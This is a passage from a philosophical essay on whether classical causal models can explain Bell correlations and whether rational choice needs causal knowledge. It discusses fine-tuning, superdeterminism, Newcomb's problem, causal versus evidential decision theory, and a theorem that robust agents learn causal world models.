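2. *X* must have some causal link with *A*, because the two are correlated. An arrow from *A* to *B* would therefore connect *X* with *B* and make them correlated too. An arrow from *B* to *A* would do the same for *Y* and *A*. So only a hidden common cause can link the two results.
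3. An arrow from *A* back to *X* would connect *X* with *B* through that common cause, so it is excluded as well, and so is an arrow from *B* to *Y*.
4. In every diagram that remains, the probabilities have the form

*P*(*A*, *B* | *X*, *Y*) = Σ *P*(λ) *P*(*A* | *X*, λ) *P*(*B* | *Y*, λ)

where the sum runs over the values of λ. This is the form from which Bell's limit follows, so *S* cannot exceed 2.

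Every classical causal model that reproduces the Bell correlations must therefore violate faithfulness. Its parameters have to be fine-tuned so that a statistical dependence that a causal influence would normally produce cancels exactly.

A simple model shows how station A could influence station B's results without B being able to detect it. Suppose the source tosses a fair coin to choose +1 or −1 and sends the value to both stations. Station A records it. Station B records it too, unless both settings are 1, in which case B records the opposite. A's setting thus affects B's result instantly at any distance, and the pair wins every round of the CHSH game. (Reversing B's result at random in 14.6% of rounds lowers the score to the quantum 85.4%.) Yet B records +1 half the time whatever A does, so B's results alone don't reveal A's setting. This is true only if the coin is exactly fair. If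 it gave +1 in 60% of rounds, then with B's setting at 1, B would record +1 60% of the time when A chose 0 and 40% when A chose 1. A could then send messages faster than light.

*Is causality fundamental?* (Foster, 2020) reports that Eric Cavalcanti and J. C. Pearl reached a similar conclusion in 2019, proving that classical causal models can accommodate entanglement only by adding correlations that nobody could detect.

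Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, compares assuming faithfulness to seeing a chair and inferring that there is one chair rather than two, with the first exactly hiding the second. The assumption can fail when causal influences cancel out. Room temperature affects the human body, for example, but over a wide range the body compensates, so its own temperature does not vary with the room's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in physics points out that the body has a structure that maintains this balance. For entangled particles, the cancellation would have to be a general feature of systems that violate Bell's limit, and it is unclear what would maintain it.

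### Keeping classical causes

Bohm's theory, with its instant influence between distant particles, has to be fine-tuned so that the influence cannot carry a signal. Antony Valentini proposes that this tuning arises because the particles have settled into a kind of equilibrium, much as the air in a room settles to an even temperature. In equilibrium, their positions follow the Born rule and the influence cannot carry a signal. But equilibrium is never perfect, so small departures from it should make faster-than-light signals possible in principle, a consequence Valentini accepts. Physicists know of no such signals. Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì instead treat the absence of signals as a permanent feature of the theory, but then no physical process explains the tuning.

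The problem is worse if the influence travels faster than light but at a finite speed. Jean-Daniel Bancal and colleagues showed that people could then use it to send signals, though not in the ordinary two-particle test. Superdeterminism avoids anything faster than light, but it also needs fine-tuning, because whatever fixes A's setting must also influence B's result without leaving a correlation between the two.

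Backward causation is another way to respect the speed of light. A's choice of setting affects the pair's earlier state at the source, and the second particle carries the influence forward to B. But this still connects *X* with *B*, so without fine-tuning the two would be correlated and A could send signals to B. Wood and Spekkens's theorem covers only diagrams without loops, so it doesn't apply to some versions of backward causation, which have loops. But those versions raise the old question of what stops an effect from preventing its own cause.

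In *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias*, the philosopher Price (2026) suggests that the correlations between entangled particles result from selection. In a wartime story that may be apocryphal, bombers came home with bullet holes in some places and almost none in others, and Abraham Wald realised that planes hit in those other places had not returned. Selection can also correlate two fair coins. If somebody discards every round in which both land heads, then in the remaining rounds a head on one coin guarantees a tail on the other.

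Price considers a source that chooses at random among four standard entangled states. If both stations measure upright, two of the states always give matching results and the other two always give opposite ones, so the results are uncorrelated over all the rounds. The same is true for every other choice of settings. When physicists sort the rounds by state, each group contains Bell correlations. Price argues that a physicist who always prepares the same state has selected one group in advance, like a laboratory that breeds only white mice and so never sees diseases vary with coat colour.

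Some Bell tests do select rounds after the event. Two sources each produce an entangled pair, and a joint measurement on one particle from each pair has several possible results. The other two particles show Bell correlations only when physicists sort the rounds by that result. The Delft experiment worked this way. In an ordinary test, there need not be any other groups of rounds to leave out, and Price has to assume that the four states would be equally likely if nobody controlled the source.

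Wood and Spekkens's theorem does not exclude Price's proposal. Wood and Spekkens leave common effects out of their diagrams because a common effect adds no correlation, but this holds only if cases are not selected by that effect. However, Price explicitly assumes the statistical link between state, settings and results. For the bombers, the link clearly arises because where a plane is hit affects whether it returns. In an ordinary Bell test, the state comes before the settings, so a similar explanation would require causation backwards in time. If Price gives only a statistical account, the proposal classifies the correlations but does not explain what produces them.

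### Changing the model or dropping the demand

Quantum causal models keep Bell's diagram but put a quantum system in place of λ. The probabilities become

*P*(*A*, *B* | *X*, *Y*) = tr[ρ (*M* ⊗ *N*)]

which is the Born rule for two stations. Here ρ is the pair's state, *M* represents getting result *A* at setting *X*, *N* represents getting result *B* at setting *Y*, ⊗ combines the two, and tr is an operation that yields a number. Adding up the probabilities over all A's results removes *X* from the formula, whatever the state and the measurements are. Nobody can signal, and nothing has to cancel.

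This approach gives up Reichenbach's equation. A quantum system does not carry a list of values that screens off one result from the other, so it is a common cause only in a new sense. Wood and Spekkens favour the approach but warn that calling it an explanation does not make it one. They also note that it changes the rules for combining probabilities. If probabilities are degrees of belief, as they think, then the right rules of inference would depend partly on experiment, so people could not work them all out in advance.

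Such models do support reasoning about what would have happened. Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2026), in *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, develop a method that combines quantum systems with ordinary variables. Suppose that A measured at 0° and got "up", while B measured at 45° with a result A has not heard. Would A have got "up" at 90° instead? On their method B's result stays fixed, because A's choice has no causal path to it. Given A's actual result, B's was "up" with probability 0.854, and a measurement by A at 90° would have agreed with B's result with that same probability. The answer is therefore "yes" with probability

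0.854² + 0.146² = 0.75

Arthur Fine proved that local models based on chance can produce only the correlations that local deterministic models can. In a 1989 essay, he asked whether Bell correlations need explaining at all. Someone who accepts chance already accepts that a long series of undetermined results can have a stable pattern, such as half "up" and half "down". A Bell correlation is a stable pattern between two such series. If the pattern within a series needs no cause, Fine saw no reason to demand one for a pattern between series.

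The two cases differ, however, because each particle's own chances are enough to produce the pattern within a series, but separate chances for the two particles cannot produce the pattern between them. Dropping the demand also causes problems elsewhere. As Beck observes, without the common cause principle researchers lose their means of identifying common causes, and a tobacco company could say that smoking and cancer just happen to go together. Fine's defenders can answer that quantum theory predicts which correlations lack a classical common cause and how strong they are. There is no comparable theory that predicts a correlation between smoking and cancer without a causal explanation.

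Brian Skyrms proposed treating the two results as one event that occurs in two places, because the common cause principle applies only to distinct events. For example, when a dart lands in a small circle and therefore also in the larger circle around it, there is no need to look for a common cause. But in the Delft experiment, the "one event" would have happened at two distant stations, each with its own setting.

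### New cases from 2026

Classical causal models also fail outside Bell's set-up, but some apparent failures come from drawing the wrong diagram. Khanna, Pusey and Colbeck (2026), in *Spurious quantum correlations*, studied a network with two hidden sources and four observed variables. Quantum theory allows correlations in this network that no classical model with the same arrows can produce. However, adding one arrow between two variables that were already indirectly linked gives a classical model that does produce them, without fine-tuning or faster-than-light influence. Khanna and colleagues call such correlations spurious. In Bell's set-up and some other networks, no alternative diagram gives such a model.

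Another result threatens quantum causal models as well. *Quantum violation of Causal Friendliness in the instrumental scenario* (Polino, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) starts from a thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner. Charlie measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory. Alice, outside, can either ask Charlie for his result or make a different measurement on the whole laboratory, Charlie included. She then sends her result to Bob, who uses it to decide how to measure a second particle entangled with the first. Because Alice influences Bob openly, the argument does not rely on the speed of light.

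The team's two main assumptions were that Charlie's result is a fact for everyone, whatever Alice does next, and that influences follow the arrows of the diagram, although the causes may be quantum or something more exotic. Together, these assumptions imply that a certain combination of averages cannot exceed 2. Quantum theory allows values up to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and in an experiment with photons the team measured a value more than 120 standard deviations above 2.

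In that experiment, the path of a single photon took the place of Charlie. Few people would say that a path observes anything, so a defender of quantum causal models can deny that there was a result inside the laboratory. This would be much harder to deny if Charlie were a person, or a machine that could report seeing a definite result. The defender would then have to say that observed results are facts only relative to an observer, or that quantum theory fails for observers.

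### Indefinite causal order

Every model so far gives each causal arrow a definite direction. *Agency under indefinite causality* (Grinbaum, 2025) describes the quantum switch, a set-up that seems to have no definite causal direction. A particle passes through Alice's laboratory and Bob's, in an order controlled by a second quantum system. One state of the control sends the particle to Alice first, and another sends it to Bob first. If the control is in a superposition of the two states, the order is indefinite in every round, rather than Alice first in some rounds and Bob first in others.

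Since 2015 several laboratories have built switches for photons. Their results agree with quantum theory and do not fit a fixed or randomly chosen order, provided that quantum theory correctly describes the equipment. A Bell test does not need this assumption about the equipment. Physicists have derived similar inequalities for causal order, but the switch by itself cannot violate them. Because the photons travel through ordinary equipment on a table, some physicists describe each operation as spread over two times and deny that the experiments create two events with no order in time. The experiments do not show that time itself can lack a definite order, though it might if gravity obeys quantum theory.

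### Einstein's worry

In a 1948 article for the journal *Dialectica*, Einstein argued that physicists must treat distant things as existing independently, each with its own state. Otherwise they could never regard any system as closed, even approximately. A chemist testing a substance in Zurich, for example, has to be able to ignore what is happening in Vienna. Without closed systems, Einstein did not see how physicists could formulate laws or test them.

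Quantum theory gives entangled particles no separate states, yet physicists have tested it more thoroughly than almost any other theory. They can test it because nobody can use entanglement to send signals. Whatever happens to one particle, the statistics for measurements on the other stay the same, so a chemist doesn't need to know what the atoms in a sample are entangled with. In Bohm's theory, the impossibility of signalling depends on fine-tuning, while in a quantum causal model it follows from the causal diagram.

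Testing a law thus requires less separateness than Einstein supposed, though it still requires some. The Delft team could calculate *S* only because each station had a stable record of its own settings and results, which they could compare.

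## Whether rational choice needs causes

The Delft physicists could establish that their results were correlated without agreeing on what caused them. But someone choosing an action needs to know what will happen if they take it, and correlations alone are not enough for that.

### Effective and ineffective strategies

Nancy Cartwright used this point in her reply to Russell, *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979). The paper begins with a letter from TIAA, which insured American college teachers. TIAA's customers lived longer on average than those of ordinary insurers, but the company admitted that buying a policy would not lengthen Cartwright's life. Similarly, French canal builders in Central America discovered that spraying oil on swamps curbed malaria but burying contaminated blankets did not. Cartwright takes such facts to be objective and argues that correlations alone cannot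 account for them.

Suppose that 2,000 patients have the same illness, and that a tablet does nothing for it. Young patients recover more often than old ones, and they also take the tablet more often:

| Patients | Recovered with the tablet | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 720 of 800 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Old | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| All | 780 of 1,000 (78%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

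Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would recommend the tablet. Cartwright's test holds fixed the other causes of the goal. Let *K*₁, *K*₂ and so on be the possible combinations of those causes. A strategy *S* is effective for a goal *G* if

Σ *P*(*G* | *S*, *K*ⱼ) *P*(*K*ⱼ) > Σ *P*(*G* | *K*ⱼ) *P*(*K*ⱼ)

Here half the patients are young, so both sides equal (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.6, and the tablet fails the test.

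The test works only if the *K*s are causes. Cartwright's example is the graduate school at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men. When statisticians compared applicants within each of the 85 departments, most of the difference disappeared, because women had tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. This defends the school because applying to a crowded department causes rejection. Nobody would have accepted the defence if the difference had disappeared after sorting applicants by how well they roller-skated. The admission figures do not show which way of sorting is right, so Cartwright concludes that people need causal laws as well as correlations.

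A follower of Hume could answer that enough further correlations would settle the matter. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) gives the example of anxiety and weight, which might each be correlated with high blood pressure but not with each other. If no common cause has been left out, researchers can infer that both affect blood pressure. Papineau once thought that causation was nothing more than such patterns of correlation, but he now rejects that view because the rules for inferring causes from correlations have exceptions, including entangled particles.

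### Observing and setting

Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it, in Woodward's sense of setting it from outside. *P*(*E* | *C*) is the probability of *E* among cases where people observe *C*, and *P*(*E* | do(*C*)) is its probability if they bring *C* about. For the patients, the probability of any combination of age, treatment and result is

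*P*(age) × *P*(tablet | age) × *P*(recovery | age, tablet)

An intervention that gives everyone the tablet removes the middle factor, because age no longer influences who takes it. The other two factors stay the same. So *P*(recovery | do(tablet)) is 0.6, while *P*(recovery | tablet) is 0.78.

A doctor can carry out such an intervention by tossing a coin to decide who gets the tablet. A radioactive source would work even better, because if nothing beforehand determines when a nucleus decays, nothing about the patients can influence who gets it. An event without a sufficient cause is therefore an ideal tool for causal reasoning.

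Hartry Field tried to accept both Russell's argument that causation is not a relation in fundamental physics and Cartwright's argument that people cannot manage without it in practice. According to *Causal Realism and the Laws of Nature* (2022), he regarded reconciling them as the central problem about causation. Cartwright had inferred that a physics without causes is incomplete, but Field compared causation to temperature and entropy. A single molecule has no temperature, but the concept is indispensable for large collections of molecules, which follow statistical patterns that the basic laws do not guarantee. Likewise, doctors may need to reason about causes even though the equations of physics do not include them. Eagle also combines the two claims in *Causal Fictionalism* (2023).

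### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers disagree about which of Pearl's two probabilities a person should use when choosing. The dispute began with a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the player to take both.

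Evidential decision theory ranks an act *A* by how good the news would be that one was going to do it:

*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*O* | *A*) *u*(*A*, *O*)

where *u*(*A*, *O*) is the value of doing *A* and getting the outcome *O*. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both is worth (0.1 × $1,001,000) + (0.9 × $1,000) = $101,000. The player should therefore take one box.

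Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about:

*U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*K*) Σ *P*(*O* | *A*, *K*) *u*(*A*, *O*)

Each *K* is a hypothesis about how the outcomes depend on the player's acts, and the player's choice does not change the probability of any *K*. The formula has the same structure as Cartwright's test. In Newcomb's problem, *K* includes what is already in the closed box. If the player's credence that this box holds the million is *q*, taking only the closed box is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so the player should take both.

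The puzzle arises even when the predictor is only moderately reliable. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, describe a version with $50 in the open box, up to $1,000 in the closed one, and a prediction based on a personality test. If the test is right only 60% of the time, the evidential value is $600 for taking only the closed box and $450 for taking both, so the theories still disagree.

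### Choosing among chances

Causal decision theory does not require causes that guarantee their effects. Suppose a technician has to leave a photographic film near a radioactive source for an hour. A shield costs $1 to fit, and a particle that hits the film will ruin $10 worth of work. The chance of a hit is 0.3 without the shield and 0.02 with it. The expected cost is $3 without the shield and $1.20 with it, so the technician should fit it. The calculation is the same whether or not anything determines when each atom decays.

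Chance does create a problem for one version of the theory. Allan Gibbard and William Harper weighted each outcome by the person's credence that it would happen if they did the act. But if decays happen by chance, there may be no fact about whether a particle would have hit an unshielded film. Someone who thinks so may regard both "it would be hit" and "it would not be hit" as false, and give each a credence of zero. Leaving the film bare would then seem to carry no risk. Weighting each outcome by its chance given the act, as the formula above does, solves this problem. Koberinski and colleagues, one of whom is Harper, likewise set the credence equal to that chance.

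Determinism poses a more serious problem for causal decision theory. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* describes someone who cares only about speaking the truth and is confident that a certain deterministic theory is true. Asked whether it is, this person should surely answer "yes". But causal decision theorists usually hold the past fixed when they consider what would happen if somebody acted differently. If the theory is true, the same past could lead to a different answer only if a law were broken, which would make the theory false. So if the theory is true and the person is about to say "yes", saying "no" would also have been truthful. If the theory is true and they are about to say "no", they are wrong, but they would have been wrong to say "yes" too. If the theory is false, "no" is the right answer. "No" is therefore never worse than "yes" and may be better, so causal decision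 theory absurdly advises someone confident in the theory to deny it.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory and that cases about determinism support its rival. His own account ranks an act by how probable a good outcome is if everything the decision does not causally affect stays as it actually is. It still relies on causes, but not on determinism.

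### Choosing without causes

Richard Jeffrey developed evidential decision theory in the 1960s. It evaluates options using only people's credences and values. Arif Ahmed defends the theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), arguing that whether an option is a sign of good outcomes matters more than what it causes. The simplest argument for the theory is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem tend to leave with a million dollars. David Lewis replied that this shows only that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The two-boxers never had a chance at the million, and the one-boxers would have gained another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

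Medical cases favour the causal theory more clearly. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, imagines that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Cancer develops in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. Fred values smoking at 1 unit and cancer at −100. The evidential value of smoking is (0.2 × −99) + (0.8 × 1) = −19, and that of not smoking is −2. Yet giving up would not change his genes, so he would lose the pleasure of smoking without reducing his risk of cancer.

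Terence Horgan defended the evidential theory by pointing out that Fred already knows how much he wants to smoke. If the gene works through that desire, his craving is already evidence that he has the gene, and his decision adds no further evidence. Under both theories, he should then smoke. Patients who know their own age can dismiss the correlation between the tablet and recovery in the same way. The defence fails if the gene affects Fred's decision directly rather than through a desire he can notice. Horgan accepted that Fred should give up smoking in that case, even though this would do nothing to prevent cancer.

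It is therefore possible to choose without causal ideas, but someone who does so will sometimes give up a benefit for evidence of a good outcome that the choice does nothing to bring about. An evidential theorist must still decide whether statistics about other people apply to someone deliberating as the theorist is, and it is hard to see how to decide this without considering what produced those statistics.

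### Bets on entangled particles

Newcomb's problem is imaginary, but Bell tests are not, and several philosophers have tried to build a real conflict between the theories out of them. In Cavalcanti's game, Alice chooses the settings at one station while a friend chooses at random at the other. She can decline to play and take $1,000. If she plays, she wins $1 million if the CHSH value *S* comes out above 2.8, and nothing otherwise. Quantum theory predicts about 2.83, so over enough rounds she is almost certain to win, and under evidential decision theory she should play. Under causal decision theory, according to Cavalcanti, the advice depends on what she thinks lies behind the correlations:

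| What Alice believes | Highest *S* she may expect | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes act instantly at a distance, as in Bohm's theory | 2.83 | Play |
| Her choice affects the particles' past | 2.83 | Play |
| A past cause fixed both her choice and the results (superdeterminism) | 2 | Take the $1,000 |
| The correlations have no cause | 2 | Take the $1,000 |

The third row works like Newcomb's problem because the particles carry lists of answers that match the settings Alice is going to choose, just as the contents of the closed box match the player's choice. A causal decision theorist must treat the lists as fixed and ignore that match. The resulting formula cannot give more than 2, because it is the one Bell used for local hidden variables.

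Cavalcanti adds that Alice need not be convinced of either of the last two hypotheses. If she gives them a combined credence ε, her causal expectation for *S* is at most 2ε + 2√2(1 − ε), and the host can set the winning score just above it. But that is not enough to make causal and evidential reasoning conflict. With ε = 0.01, she still has a 99% causal probability of beating any score slightly below 2.83, so she should play for a million dollars. The host can restore the conflict by changing the stakes. If she wins $1 for a high score and loses $1,000 for a low one, the causal value of playing is about −$9 and the evidential value is about $1.

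A referee objected that people may ignore far-fetched hypotheses, such as the idea that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. Cavalcanti answered that this hypothesis and an equally far-fetched one about *not* drinking the tea cancel each other out, whereas there are some reasons to take superdeterminism seriously.

Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, reject Cavalcanti's calculation because it treats the friend's choice as though it were Alice's own act. For her, it is part of the state of the world. Their own bets need only one person and two devices, each with settings 1, 2 and 3 and a display that reads "yes" or "no". Physics guarantees three things about the displays:

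- On the same setting, the devices always agree.
- On different settings, they agree 25% of the time.
- Each device on its own shows "yes" half the time.

In Schwarz's version of the bet, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, the bettor first puts the devices on two different settings (1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3). A bet on "same" then pays $2 if it wins, and a bet on "different" pays $1. Given the quantum probabilities, the bet on "same" has an expected value of 50 cents and the bet on "different" 75 cents.

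Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist who thinks the correlations have no cause must choose "same". If neither device influences the other, the argument goes, their chances must be independent. Let *x* and *y* be the chances of "yes" on the two devices when both have the same setting. They agree with probability

*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

This equals 1, as physics requires, only if *x* and *y* are both 0 or both 1, so each setting has a definite answer. With three settings and two possible answers, at least one pair of settings must share an answer, so the probabilities of "same" for the three pairs add up to at least 1. The best "same" bet is therefore worth at least as much as any "different" bet. For example, if the three pairs are equally likely to match, "same" is worth at least 67 cents and "different" at most 67 cents.

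Schwarz objects that Bell's theorem and the experiments rule out the independence Ahmed assumes. Someone who believes that the results are a matter of chance should use the chances in quantum theory, and will then bet on "different". Koberinski and colleagues agree, arguing that causal decision theory is about how outcomes depend on acts, and that quantum theory describes lawful dependences that may not be causal. An evidential decision theorist who accepted Ahmed's assumptions would also bet against the evidence.

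Ahmed and Caulton anticipated this objection. They suggest that the relevant chances measure how strongly an act promotes a result on one occasion, and that these chances can vary from run to run and need not match the long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues reply that Bell's theorem already allows for such variation. No matter how the chances vary, the devices would agree at least a third of the time on average over the three pairs of settings, provided the runs with each pair are a fair sample, but in the laboratory they agree a quarter of the time.

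This reply works if the results are random, but under superdeterminism the runs are not a fair sample. Koberinski and colleagues answer that another theorem, due to Bell, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker, rules out fixed lists of answers. But a superdeterminist seems to need only lists that fit the settings people actually choose, and three yes-or-no answers are easy to list. So a conflict remains for anyone who takes superdeterminism seriously. It arises because a hidden cause fixes everything, including the bet, not because a cause is missing.

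### What a versatile decision-maker must learn

Cartwright's argument shows that people who choose well draw causal distinctions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a related theorem about any decision-maker, human or machine. They measure performance by regret, which here means the difference in expected value between the best possible policy and the agent's own. The agent must keep its regret low under a wide range of interventions on its surroundings, and it is told what each intervention is but cannot practise first. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. They show that an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the surroundings from such an agent's decisions alone.

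The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that an agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether a detector will click in the next minute. An experimenter announces that with probability *q* she will trigger the detector by hand, and that otherwise she will bring up a radioactive source, which makes it click with probability 0.2. The total probability of a click is

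*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2

The best guess switches from "no click" to "click" when the probability of a click reaches one half, at *q* = 0.375. An observer who did not know the figure of 0.2 could work it out from the value of *q* at which the agent switches. The observer could also learn the direction of causation from the agent's choices. If a lamp normally lights after each click, a good agent will treat the lit lamp as evidence of a click, except when the experimenter has switched it on by hand.

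If the agent's regret is zero, the reconstructed model is exact, and when regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 simulated environments, and the models became less accurate as the allowed regret increased. They also prove that, conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can find a good policy for any goal that depends on the model's variables.

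The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on the state of the surroundings and the agent's decision does not change the parts of the surroundings that affect its score. That covers diagnosis but not steering a car, though Richens and Everitt expect that they can extend the result. The theorem also has rare exceptions, in which a cause changes the spread of its effect but not the average, so the best decision stays the same. An agent facing only a few kinds of change may need only part of the model, and one whose surroundings never change can rely on correlations. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the same information as the model, but not that the agent stores the model in a recognisable form.

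*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents whose acts do change their surroundings and who can pursue many different goals. The result does not extend to agents that look only one step ahead, because they can choose perfectly without learning how their acts change the world.

Richens and Everitt assume from the start that causal mechanisms connect the variables, so they do not prove that the world contains causes. They also assume that one can always list enough variables to include every common cause, which entangled particles call into question. The mechanisms need not determine outcomes. When the experimenter brings up the source, even an agent with zero regret guesses wrong one time in five. The model that an observer recovers from the agent's decisions contains the probability 0.2 but does not determine which minutes will have a click.
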